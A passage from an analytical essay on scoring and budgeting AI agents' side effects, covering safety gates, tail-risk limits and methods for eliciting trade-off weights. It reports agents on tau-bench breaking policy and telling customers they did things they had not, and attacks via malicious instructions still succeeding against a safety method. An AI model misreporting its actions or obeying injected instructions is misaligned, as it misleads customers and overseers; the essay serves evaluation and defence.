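The limits in the table are strict because together they use up the budget: 40 hours, $300, one step and eight records add 0.1975. Under these limits both runs have to stop, although the plain sum accepts both. The team could instead set each limit at the most the sum would accept if that deviation were the only one, up to the top of its range: 100 hours, $2,000, two steps and 20 records. But an agent could then use all four allowances in the same run and reach 0.55. Separate budgets therefore either stop runs that the sum would accept or allow totals that it wouldn't. They suit deviations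 that the team doesn't want to trade against each other, and they can also select some options that no set of weights would.

Ye and Tan tested their limits on 70 programming problems. Agents with a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision used 90% fewer tokens than agents with six rounds and no token limit. The limited agents solved 52.9% of the problems and the others solved 60.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the limited agents used only 3,461 tokens on average, far below the token limit, so the cap on rounds and the budget reminders in their instructions probably caused most of the reduction.

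In another of their experiments, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it. Providers report token use only after a call has finished, so a monitor can prevent the next expensive call but not the current one. This kind of overrun is tolerable when it only costs money. To prevent irreversible harm, the gate has to check each action before the agent takes it, as *Soteria* does with tool calls.

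### What gates did to a benchmark

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, applied gates to tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents help simulated airline and retail customers. Their method, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, starts with the benchmark's own result, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It multiplies this by six checks that are also 1 or 0:

- The agent's actions followed company policy.
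- The agent described the policy correctly.
- The agent did what it told the customer it had done.
- The agent reported prices, dates and other data accurately.
- The agent respected the customer's stated wishes.
- The agent answered the customer's questions.

A single 0 makes the product 0. If the method averaged the seven numbers instead, an agent that completed the task but broke company policy would still score 0.86.

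| Model | Retail success | After gating | Airline success | After gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved at least one violation. On retail tasks, Mistral was 7 points ahead of Kimi before gating and 11 points behind after it. Consistency fell even more. GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts at 58% of the retail tasks, but did so without any violations on only 24%.

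GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own. People confirmed 89.3% of a random sample of 150 of its findings and about 94–95% of the 131 airline successes it had marked as corrupt, so most of the reported violations were real. These checks covered only violations the judge had reported, so it may have missed others.

It is less clear that all six checks should be gates. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats every violation as equally disqualifying, and suggest grading violations by risk. An agent that misquotes a fare rule fails just like one that issues a forbidden refund, and misstatements of policy made up 48% of Kimi's airline violations. Most companies would pay something to avoid a misquoted rule, but they wouldn't give up every other benefit to do so.

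Each gate also adds false alarms. If six independent checks each wrongly fail 5% of clean runs, together they reject about 26% of them. A team should therefore use few gates and reserve them for breaches that a program can detect reliably.

### The objection that a gate is an infinite exchange rate

If no saving can make up for a breach, the exchange rate between the breach and money is infinite. This causes trouble when a breach is merely possible, because we usually weigh a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, and an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite. A one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the database would then outweigh every benefit of the migration.

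Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, raises this problem for any theory that gives one consideration absolute priority over another. He sees three possible responses:

- **Zero tolerance** forbids any action that might cause a breach. Since nearly every command has some chance of destroying data, the agent couldn't migrate anything.
- **Full tolerance** forbids an action only if a breach is certain. That is almost never the case, so the gate would have no effect.
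- **A threshold** forbids an action if the probability of a breach is above some level, and allows ordinary trade-offs below it.

A very high finite price avoids this choice. If destroying the database counts as a $10 million loss, a one-in-a-million chance of destroying it has an expected cost of $10, so the agent can carry on. A one-in-ten chance has an expected cost of $1 million, which is enough to stop it. This is a serious alternative, but it only works if the estimates of probabilities and benefits are roughly right, and the agent will often have made those estimates itself.

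Anthropic defends its own gates on the grounds that case-by-case calculation is too easy to get wrong or to manipulate. Claude must never, for example, help create weapons capable of mass casualties or substantially undermine the company's ability to oversee its models. Anthropic accepts that such rules will be wrong in a few cases but thinks reliability is worth more, and it tells Claude to become more suspicious when it meets a persuasive argument for breaking one. On this view, a gate can be justified even if the harm isn't infinitely bad.

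The objection is also weaker when the gate makes the agent stop and ask a person for approval. The person may say yes, so the harm has infinite weight only when the agent acts alone. Zero tolerance would still be unworkable, because the agent would ask about every command.

Another way to reduce the problem is to define gates by actions instead of outcomes. The monitor can't predict whether a switch will lose data, but it can check whether a backup exists. Anthropic's hard constraints likewise cover only what Claude does, not what it should prevent, so Claude can always comply with all of them by refusing. Refusing can also do harm, since an agent that halts halfway through a migration may leave customers with an incomplete database. The monitor should therefore check for the backup before the agent starts copying, when stopping would do little harm.

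### Limiting the probability of a breach

Some outcomes have too many possible causes for a list of forbidden actions to cover them all. For these, the team can adopt Huemer's third response and limit the probability of the outcome, for example to a 1-in-10,000 chance of permanent data loss per migration. Anthropic's hard constraints are similar but don't use a number. They apply when Claude knows an action is in a forbidden category or thinks it "quite likely", and Claude uses ordinary judgement in less certain cases. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which is about major industrial accidents, refers to a scheme with three regions of risk. The regulator treats the highest region as unacceptable, and risk is weighed against cost below it.

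A tail-risk budget limits the worst outcomes instead of a single probability. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give each run one safety budget for all its steps. Before each step, their system does the following:

1. It samples several possible results of the proposed action and estimates the safety cost of each.
2. It takes a weighted average of the costliest results, with the most weight on the worst.
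3. It compares this figure with the remaining budget, and rejects the action if the figure is higher.
4. After a rejection, it tries other actions. If these fail too, it ends the run with a safe response.

Suppose an action has a 1% chance of costing 1,000 and otherwise costs nothing. Its average cost is 10, which fits within a budget of 20. But its average cost over the worst 5% of results is 200, even with equal weights, so the system would reject it.

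In tests where attackers gave the agent malicious instructions, attacks with GPT-5.2 succeeded 48.4% of the time under the full method and 77.75% when Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with an ordinary average. The tail measure helped a lot, but almost half the attacks still succeeded. Sampling is also a weak way to find rare disasters, because ten samples will miss a 1-in-100 result about 90% of the time. Since all harms draw on the same budget, the agent can still trade one for another.

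A limit on probability has to specify what it applies to. Huemer shows that two actions can each stay below the threshold but exceed it together. If the limit is 1 in 1,000 per action, an agent could take 50 actions with a risk of 0.0009 each, and the chance of at least one breach would be 4.4%. The team can fix this by applying the limit to the whole run, but risk still accumulates across runs. If a thousand migrations each carry a risk of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%.

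Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, criticises rules that ignore possibilities below a certain probability, because their verdicts depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. For example, a 1-in-8,000 chance of losing the database exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000, but if the team lists disk failure and a faulty command as separate risks of 1 in 16,000 each, both pass. Such rules also ignore all differences below the threshold, so a risk of 1 in 11,000 counts the same as one in a billion, and losing one customer's data counts the same as losing everyone's.

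The team could include risks below the threshold in the weighted sum, much as the British scheme does. It would then have to give a finite weight to a harm it had declared untradeable, and explain why that weight becomes infinite at exactly 1 in 10,000.

Finally, someone has to estimate the probability of a breach, and a clean record is weak evidence that it is low. Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 runs, but Li and colleagues calculate that the results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 8.81% across scenarios like theirs. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, the team would need about 30,000 independent migrations without a breach. Few teams will run that many, so they will have to base their estimates mainly on how reliable the backups are and what the agent has permission to delete.

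## Eliciting the weights

So far the migration team's weights (0.50 for records, 0.30 for skipped steps, 0.15 for money and 0.05 for compute) have had no stated basis. Because the weights must add up to 1, the team can set all four with three judgements, comparing the full range of one deviation with the full range of each of the others. Methods of eliciting weights give different results in practice, although they all use these ratios from people in some form and should in theory agree. The differences are large enough to change how much a skipped backup adds to the score.

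### Rating importance directly

The quickest method has three steps:

1. List the deviations.
2. Ask each judge to divide 100 points among them according to importance.
3. Divide each deviation's points by 100.

People answer this question readily, but it leaves out the ranges, and a weight has no meaning without them. The answers also tend to be close together. *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) reports that Schoemaker and Waid compared direct ratings with three other methods in 1982 and found that the direct weights had the smallest spread. If the true weights are far apart but the elicited ones are close together, the score will count severe harms too little and trivial ones too much.

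### Swing weighting

Swing weighting puts the ranges into the question, and Morton describes it as the most popular method in this branch of decision analysis. A "swing" is the improvement from the worst level of a deviation to the best. The migration team would proceed as follows:

1. Imagine a run in which everything is at its worst: 100 extra hours, $2,000 of extra spending, four skipped steps and 50 wrongly changed records.
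2. Choose the one deviation that it would most like to bring back to zero, and give that swing 100 points.
3. Choose the next one, and give it points in proportion. A swing that is worth half as much gets 50.
4. Continue until every swing has points.
5. Divide each number by the total.

| Swing | Points | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Changed records, from 50 to 0 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Skipped steps, from 4 to 0 | 60 | 0.30 |
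| Extra money, from $2,000 to $0 | 30 | 0.15 |
| Extra compute, from 100 hours to 0 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Total | 200 | 1.00 |

The 100 points are for the improvement from 50 records to none, not for records in general. If the range had been only five records, the same team should have given that swing 10 points, no more than it gave compute.

The points shouldn't depend on the imagined run being bad in every respect. If the team would give different points when the other three deviations are at zero, the deviations aren't independent, and a weighted sum is the wrong formula.

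Swing weighting is in current use. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) used it in interviews with stakeholders. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (Washton and Toma, 2026) includes it in a framework for judging AI systems that screen people for opioid misuse.

One more question can check the result. If one run skips all four steps but changes no records, and another skips no steps, how many records would the second run have to change to be equally bad? The answer should be 30 if the weights are right, because skipping all four steps scores 60 points and changing 50 records scores 100.

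If the team answers 20 instead, its answers imply only 40 points for skipped steps. The weights would then be 0.56 for records, 0.22 for steps, 0.17 for money and 0.06 for compute, and a skipped step would be as bad as 5 records instead of 7.5. Neither answer is automatically right, so the team should decide which it would rather defend.

### Trade-off questions

Trade-off weighting, also known as indifference weighting, gets all the weights from questions like that one:

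1. Describe two runs that differ in only two deviations. Each run has one of them at its worst and the other at zero.
2. Ask which run is worse.
3. Reduce the deviation in the worse run until the judge finds the two equally bad.
4. Write the answer as an equation. If 30 changed records are as bad as four skipped steps, then the weight of steps equals the weight of records times v(30), the value function's result for 30 records.
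5. Do the same for other pairs until there is one equation fewer than there are deviations, and solve them together with the condition that the weights add up to 1.

The migration team would get its original weights if it equated four skipped steps with 30 records, $2,000 with 15 records, and 100 compute hours with 5 records.

Step 3 matters because only the deviation with the larger swing can be adjusted to match the other. For example, nobody could match 50 changed records by adding skipped steps, because the range for skipped steps ends at four.

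The weights inferred from these answers also depend on the value function. With a straight line, v(30) is 0.6. With the steepening curve (x/50)², it is 0.36, so the same answer about the same two runs implies a much smaller weight for skipped steps. The team therefore has to settle the shape of each curve first. Swing points don't depend on the curve, because a swing always covers the whole range.

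People find these questions hard. Of 373 people who answered them in a study by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 35 reduced a deviation all the way to the end of its range. This implies, for example, that a job with the highest salary and the worst career prospects is no better than one with the worst of both, so salary has no weight. Another 36 were perfectly consistent across all pairs, but only because they rated everything equally important.

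### Pricing out

If money is one of the deviations, the team can express everything in dollars:

1. For each of the other deviations, ask how much extra spending would be as bad as its whole range.
2. Use the top of the money range as the figure for money itself.
3. Divide each figure by the total.

The team's weights correspond to $6,667 for 50 records, $4,000 for four steps, $667 for 100 compute hours and $2,000 for money, which total about $13,333. The first two sums are far above the money range of $2,000, so the judge has to imagine overspending that the score was not meant to cover. The calculation also assumes that the effect of overspending stays linear above $2,000.

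Pricing out has the worst experimental record of the methods here. Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt compared four methods in 1991: swing weighting, trade-off questions, pricing out, and SMART, which starts by giving 10 points to the least important attribute and works upward. According to Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's summary, the weights from pricing out did not correlate with those from any other method, while SMART and swing weighting agreed best. This doesn't prove that the dollar answers were wrong, but it does mean that a team shouldn't rely on them alone. Whether a judge's price matches the actual cost of repairs or damages is a separate question.

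### Pairwise comparison

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, asks about every pair:

1. For each pair of deviations, ask which is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important).
2. Enter the answers in a table. If records against money is 3, then money against records is 1/3.
3. Calculate the weights that fit the table best.
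4. Check whether the answers contradict one another, and ask again if they do.

Four deviations need six comparisons. Seven need 21, as *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026) notes for its own seven-part score. If the migration team rounds the ratios of its swing points to whole numbers and replaces 10 with 9, the highest number available, it gets this table:

| | Records | Steps | Money | Compute |
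|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 1 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Steps | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Money | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Compute | 1/9 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 |

The usual calculation finds the table's principal eigenvector. Multiplying the table by this set of weights gives the same weights scaled by a constant factor λ. Here the weights are 0.50, 0.29, 0.16 and 0.05.

If the answers were perfectly consistent, λ would equal the number of deviations, n. It is 4.010 here because the table contains a small contradiction. Records are twice as important as steps, and steps are twice as important as money, which would make records four times as important as money, but the table has 3. The consistency index is (λ − n)/(n − 1), or 0.0035. Dividing it by 0.90, the average index of random tables of this size, gives a consistency ratio of 0.004. By convention, a ratio below 0.1 is acceptable.

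That standard can be hard to meet, even with training. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, had pairs of law students weight the criteria for legal questions after extensive training, but had to discard 12 of the 20 sets of answers because the criteria were invalid or inconsistent. Algorithms can repair an inconsistent table automatically, but it is safer to ask the expert to resolve the inconsistency, because *Doc2AHP* (2026) warns that automatic repairs can distort what the expert meant.

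A low consistency ratio shows only that a judge's answers agree with each other. The standard AHP question doesn't mention ranges, and a judge who ignores the ranges in every comparison can still be perfectly consistent.

The verbal labels also cause problems. The normal scale assigns "slightly more important" a ratio of 3, while an alternative "balanced" scale assigns it 1.5. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen gave some participants one scale and some the other, and each phrase was about equally common in both groups. Participants were evidently choosing words and paying little attention to the numbers. For the migration team, "records are slightly more important than steps" would make one skipped step as bad as 4.2 records on the normal scale and 8.3 on the balanced scale.

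### Weights from a ranking alone

If people can't give reliable ratios, the team could ask only for an order. The best-known formula, rank-order centroid, takes the average of all the sets of weights that agree with the ranking. With n deviations, the one in position i gets

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n).

For four deviations, the top-ranked one gets a weight of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.52, and the others get 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06. These are very close to the migration team's weights, but only by luck. A team that thought 50 changed records were a hundred times as bad as four skipped steps would get the same weights if it ranked the deviations in the same order.

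A cruder method has a judge compare every pair of items and weights each item by how often it wins. NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire about mental workload, weights its six dimensions this way. *Weight watchers* (Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues, 2021) shows that a consistent judge always gives the top dimension a weight of 0.33 and the last a weight of 0, however large or small the judge thinks the differences in importance are. With four deviations, the weights would be 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. If compute ranked last, the agent could use any amount of it without raising its score.

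Ranking formulas are a reasonable stopgap. In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's data, the centroid weights gave the same best option as direct rating, SMART, swing weighting or trade-off questions for 76–78% of people. But a ranking gives only the order of importance, so the formula sets the exchange rates between criteria, and nobody on the team has agreed to those rates.

### Why the methods disagree

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's experiment is the most useful comparison because the participants were making a choice of their own. Each of 407 people, mostly students, described three jobs or careers they might realistically take and chose two to five attributes to judge them by. They then weighted the attributes with five methods in random order.

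| Method | Weight of top attribute ÷ weight of second | Largest weight ÷ smallest, with five attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 1.3–1.6 | 3.9 |
| Swing weighting | 1.2–1.5 | 3.5 |
| Trade-off questions | 1.4–1.6 | 4.8 |
| SMART | 1.5–1.8 | 6.2 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 2.2–2.4 | 5.6–6.5 |
| AHP, normal scale | 3.8–3.9 | 7.1–7.4 |

The ranges cover averages from different groups of participants. Direct rating, swing weighting and trade-off questions gave similar ratios, while the normal AHP scale made the top attribute look almost four times as important as the second. Even so, all five methods ranked the same job first for 69% of people. That agreement is more reassuring to a person choosing a job than to a team setting an agent's budget, because the budget depends on the exchange rates themselves.

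Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen attribute the differences mainly to the numbers that each method suggests. In swing weighting, which starts at 100, 62% of people used only multiples of ten. Hardly anyone went outside the range from 10 to 100 in either swing weighting or SMART. People seem to pick round numbers to express an order, and the method then treats those numbers as precise ratios.

The migration team's 100, 60, 30 and 10 fit this pattern exactly, so the team should be suspicious of them, especially the lowest. Giving compute 10 points means that 100 extra hours are as bad as five wrongly changed records. If the team thinks 100 hours are only as bad as half a record, compute should get 1 point, which few people would think of using.

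Participants in the experiment worked alone, with no analyst and no chance to revise. A facilitated group might do better, though Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, notes that nobody had systematically tested this. The advice in both works is to use more than one method and discuss the differences. For the migration team, swing weighting followed by two or three trade-off questions would take less than an hour.

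### When the range changes

Suppose an agent changes 400 records in one bad run. The range stops at 50, so this scores the same as changing 50 records. The team extends the range to 0–500 but leaves the weight at 0.50. Each record now adds 0.001 instead of 0.01, and its dollar equivalent falls from $133 to about $13. The team wanted the score to penalize large incidents more heavily, but an agent with a budget of 0.20 can now alter 200 records instead of 20.

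With a straight-line value function, going from 500 records to none is worth ten times as much as going from 50 to none. That swing should therefore get 1,000 points, which brings the total to 1,100:

| Deviation | Points | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|
| Changed records, 0–500 | 1,000 | 0.909 |
| Skipped steps, 0–4 | 60 | 0.055 |
| Extra money, $0–2,000 | 30 | 0.027 |
| Extra compute, 0–100 hours | 10 | 0.009 |

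A record is worth $133 again. The budget has to shrink in the same proportion as the unchanged swings, from 0.20 to about 0.036.

Few people would arrive at 0.909 by judgement. In 1993 von Nitzsch and Weber devised an index of how much people adjust their weights when a range changes. It is 0 if they don't adjust at all and 1 if they adjust as much as the formula requires. Von Nitzsch and Weber's figures ran from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. In five of six experiments by Beattie and Baron, the weights did not change with the range. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects these results.

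In Fischer's *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, the index was 0.12 for direct rating, 0.62 for swing weighting and 0.63–0.78 for trade-off questions. Asking about the range clearly helps, but even with the best method, people didn't adjust their weights enough for it. Fischer also found that trade-off questions put more weight on the most important attribute than the other two methods did. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen looked for a wider spread of weights under trade-off questions than under swing weighting and didn't find one.

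Partial adjustment can still distort the score badly. If the team raised the points for records to 300 instead of 1,000, each record would be worth $40, less than a third of its old value. So after changing a range, the team should calculate the new weights from the old exchange rates rather than ask people to judge them again. New judgements are needed only if the wider range includes harms of a different kind, such as losing so much data that the service has to close.

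### Fixed scales

Many analysts set each range from the worst to the best of the options they are comparing. Monat calls this a local scale and shows how it can exaggerate trivial differences. On the original ranges, run P scored 0.17 and run Q 0.18. On a local scale, the worse run on each deviation scores 1 and the better one 0. P was worse on compute, money and records, so with unchanged weights it would score 0.70 and Q 0.30. The $200 difference in their spending would count as much as the full $2,000 did on the original range.

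Monat proposes a fixed "global" scale instead. The judge chooses one level that would be terrible and another that would be excellent, based on general experience rather than the options at hand. The judge then gives ordinary importance weights, which stay the same from one decision to the next.

In Monat's first experiment, 42 students and staff compared three cars whose prices differed by at most $200. The Cavalier was $100 cheaper than the Saturn and equal or worse in everything else. With local scales and swing weights, 14% of people scored the Cavalier higher than the Saturn, compared with none using global scales and importance weights. A similar test with televisions gave 23% and 0%, but a third test, with electric guitars, showed almost no difference. Monat deliberately chose cases in which local scales were likely to fail, and judged the answers by what a sensible buyer would prefer.

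The proposal moves the difficult judgement from the weights to the ends of the scale, and people disagree about those too. The car buyers' idea of a terrible price ranged from $22,000 to $60,000. If one manager thinks 50 changed records would be terrible and another thinks 500 would be, and both give records half the importance, the first values a record at $133 and the second at $13. One person's scale can also change over time. Monat mentions a colleague who considered 40 cents a terrible price for a gallon of gasoline in 1973 and $4 a terrible price decades later. Importance weights make sense only if people have such a range in mind when they give them, and Monat acknowledges that this is still a hypothesis.

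Fixed ranges are clearly right for an agent's score, because the monitor has to score each run as it happens, before there are any others to compare it with. The team can still ask swing questions about those ranges, so using fixed ranges is no reason to go back to importance ratings. Monat objects that this corrects for the range twice, but I see no double correction in the arithmetic, because the value function divides by the range and the swing weight multiplies by what that same range is worth.

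### Splitting one harm into several

People tend to give a deviation more weight when they divide it into parts. Several studies from the late 1980s found this, and the effect is clear in group averages reported by Pöyhönen. People gave one objective about half the total weight when they judged it as a whole, but 64% when they weighted its four parts separately. Individuals varied a lot, though. One person in the same group gave the objective 77% as a whole and 79% in parts, and some people gave an attribute less weight when they split it.

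The migration team may need to split the count of changed records into those with a backup and those without. A ranking formula handles this split badly even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose the judge divides the 0.50 weight for records into 0.25 for each kind. Skipped steps, at 0.30, now rank first. The centroid formula raises their weight from 0.27 to 0.46 and cuts the combined weight of records from 0.52 to 0.41. A skipped step now counts the same as about $2,540, up from about $930, although the judge's priorities haven't changed.

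The remedy is to weight records as a whole first, then divide that weight between the two kinds. The team can also weight all five deviations at once and compare the totals. A large gap between them shows that the list's layout is affecting the weights.

### Other common mistakes

Keeney identifies 12 mistakes that people frequently make with value trade-offs. Besides ignoring the range, a team that weights an agent's deviations should watch for these:

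- **Raising a weight to be on the safe side.** If the team doubles the points for records to 200, the weight of skipped steps falls from 0.30 to 0.20. With the budget still at 0.20, the agent can now skip four steps instead of two. Caution about one harm is leniency about the others, so any safety margin belongs in the budget.
- **Weighting something that matters only because of its effects.** Compute that matters only for its cost belongs in the money figure.
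- **Assuming that one exchange rate holds everywhere.** It does so only where the value functions are straight lines.
- **Asking each question only once.** Without a second question about the same trade-off, the team has no way to notice a careless answer.

### Combining several judges

Morton suggests that each member of a group write down a score privately before anyone discusses it, so the conversation can focus on the differences. He also suggests that technical experts score the options and representatives of the people affected set the weights. In the migration example, engineers would estimate how many records an error damages, and the database's owner and someone who speaks for the customers would decide how bad that is.

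Suppose the owner gives the original weights, which value a record at $133. A finance manager gives 100 points to skipped steps, 60 to money, 30 to records and 10 to compute, which values a record at $20. There are several ways to average these opinions:

| What the team averages | Value of one record |
|---|---|
| The two sets of weights | $58 |
| The two dollar values | $77 |
| The number of records per dollar | $35 |
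| The two dollar values, by geometric mean | $52 |

The geometric mean, the square root of $133 × $20, at least gives the same answer whether the team counts dollars per record or records per dollar. But none of these figures matches either person's view, and Pöyhönen warns that a group average can be an opinion that nobody in the group holds.

Keeping the disagreement visible is often better. Pöyhönen describes "preference programming", in which people give intervals instead of single numbers and narrow them only until one option comes out ahead. Here the interval for a record would be $20 to $133. If a run gets the same result at both ends, the two judges don't need to agree on a value for that run. If the result depends on where the true value lies in the interval, the person accountable for the migration has to choose and should write down the reason.

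### Inferring weights from decisions

Some people find it easier to judge whole runs than to judge weights. If the team says that run Q was worse than run P, it rules out every set of weights that would put P behind. The condition is

0.5 × steps > 0.7 × compute + 0.1 × money + 0.18 × records,

where each word stands for the weight of that deviation and each number is the difference between the two runs as a share of the range. The original weights pass, with 0.15 on the left and 0.14 on the right. Equal weights fail, with 0.125 and 0.245. Each further comparison rules out more.

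*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses this method to evaluate answers from language models. It starts with every set of weights that gives each criterion at least 0.01, and asks each evaluator for at most four comparisons. It then ranks a new pair of answers only if all the remaining sets of weights rank the pair the same way. If an evaluator's comparisons contradict one another, it goes back to all the sets it started with. Vetoes need a separate rule because no comparison within a weighted sum can express them.

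With more data, the team could derive the weights statistically. *CM-LRS* scores language models for work in capital markets, and its default weights come from practitioners' judgement. For a specific deployment, it recommends recording which outputs human reviewers accept and fitting the weights to those decisions, and it calls this the most rigorous of five methods. The fitted weights will include the reviewers' blind spots. For example, if reviewers never noticed skipped steps, the regression will give skipped steps a weight near zero. *CM-LRS* also lists principal component analysis, which needs no human judgement, but notes that it captures how much a measure varies, not how much it matters.

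*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the exchange rates unchanged, and that choices can't reveal this number. For the same reason, the team can't work out where to set the budget from comparisons between runs alone, so it also has to ask which runs were only just acceptable.

### Language models as a source of weights

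A language model can quickly make the many comparisons needed to set weights. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3.5 models. Agents playing an intake worker, a doctor and a scheduler rated the importance of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime in a clinic. The ratings differed between roles and changed sensibly with the clinic's circumstances. When the agents discussed their ratings over three rounds, the differences between roles could disappear or even reverse, whereas simple averaging preserved them. A team that uses several simulated stakeholders should therefore collect their answers separately.

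Boresta and colleagues also inferred weights from choices between pairs of plans for an emergency department. The choices depended largely on which plan came first in the prompt. The plans' outcomes helped predict the choice on new pairs in only two of six combinations of model and role. Weights fitted to the other four would mostly reflect the order of the plans.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by asking a model about each pair of criteria in both orders and counting a preference only if the two answers agree. It then calculates weights as in AHP and asks the model to reconsider if its comparisons are too inconsistent. On six benchmarks, these weights predicted people's preferences between two responses better than either equal weights or weights that a model assigned all at once.

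This is good evidence that models can tell major criteria from minor ones, but weaker evidence about exchange rates. The model only picks which criterion is more important, and the method enters the same fixed ratio for every preference. If a model ranked the migration team's deviations in the usual order, a changed record would be worth $160 at a ratio of 4 and $360 at a ratio of 9, so whoever picks the ratio determines the dollar value.

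Han and colleagues had models carry out the whole AHP procedure on legal questions, and the results depended heavily on the model. With AHP instructions, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 73.3% to 78.3%, while Llama 3's fell from 68.3% to 53.3%. Both are small, old models, so newer ones may well follow the steps more reliably. But a model can follow the steps and still get the weights wrong, and the test measured only the final answers.

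Researchers have also worked out the exchange rates implied by models' own choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between outcomes, such as different numbers of lives saved in different countries, fitted a curve to the value of each, and calculated how much of one outcome the model treated as equal to another. GPT-4o valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan, though nobody had chosen these rates and few people would defend them.

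The rates aren't stable either. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in five contexts: with no stated task, or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, but the exchange rates did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, with a median factor of 3.68, so more capable models don't obviously give more stable rates. A factor of 2.47 would raise the weight of a changed record from $133 to $329, or lower it to $54.

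Even the currency used for prices can change the weights. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) estimated how much models would pay for features of a hotel room, and the estimates changed when prices were in US dollars instead of Hong Kong dollars. In one run, Llama 70B's choices implied that it would pay extra for a lower floor.

A model can still save the team a lot of work by writing the swing and trade-off questions, converting the answers into dollars and skipped steps, and pointing out contradictions. If the team also wants the model's opinion on the weights, it should ask in both orders and in several contexts, and treat the spread of answers as a range to discuss. But people with a stake in the migration should answer the questions themselves, because weights are one of the few places where they can specify their preferences in advance. *The Innate Economic Preferences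 of Language Models* (2026) describes the underlying issue as whose preferences a model imposes, since a person who delegates decisions can't specify her own for every case.

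## Justifying an exchange rate

Under the migration team's weights, one wrongly changed record does about $133 of harm. If a customer asks why, the team can answer that it gave records 100 points and money 30. That answer honestly reports the team's preferences, but the customer can't check it, and somebody with other preferences has no reason to accept it. A justification has to rest on evidence other people can examine, such as an invoice, a repair log or a count of complaints, so that they can show where the figure is wrong.

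Someone has to decide which losses count, so evidence alone can't settle a rate, but it does make disagreements easier to resolve. One manager may value a record at $133 and another at $20 only because they disagree about how often a wrong record leads to a complaint, which they can look up.

### Market prices

Compute is the easiest deviation to price because anyone can rent it. Under the weights, an extra hour of compute counts as much as $6.67. If the agent's model ran on rented Nvidia chips, an hour would have cost $2.95 on an H100 and $9.52 on the newer B200 at the end of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

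With H100s, the team's rate is $3.72 above the rental price. Delay is a plausible reason for the gap, since staff may have to wait for the agent. By default, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) values an hour at work at twice the pre-tax wage, to cover taxes, benefits and overheads (Kearsley, 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). At the median US wage of $24.43, that comes to $48.86, so the gap is reasonable if each extra compute hour makes somebody wait about four and a half minutes. If the agent runs overnight and nobody waits, the rate should fall to the rental price of $2.95. With B200s, the rate of $6.67 is already less than the team pays, and counting delay widens the gap.

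This assumes that the rental bill isn't already in the extra-money figure. If it is, delay has to account for the whole $6.67, or about eight minutes of somebody's time per hour.

The H100 has no single market price, either. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) also reported a median advertised price of $3.53. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98. Prices also change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The team should therefore use the price in its own contract and record the date next to it.

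A market price shows what a buyer must give up to get one more unit. It leaves out harm to anyone else, and most side effects have no market price, because customers don't sell the right to alter their records.

### Repair cost and expected loss

For a changed record, the most obvious evidence is the cost of correcting it. In the earlier example, that was $20 with a backup and $500 without one, neither of which is close to $133. The team could check both costs against time sheets.

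Repair cost is a sensible minimum when the repair is worth doing, but it understates the harm if the customer has already suffered from the error, and it misses errors that nobody notices. Governments made a similar mistake in the 1960s and 1970s, when analysts valued a life at the victim's expected earnings, as the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) recounts. Earnings were easy to look up, but people don't value their family and friends mainly for what they earn.

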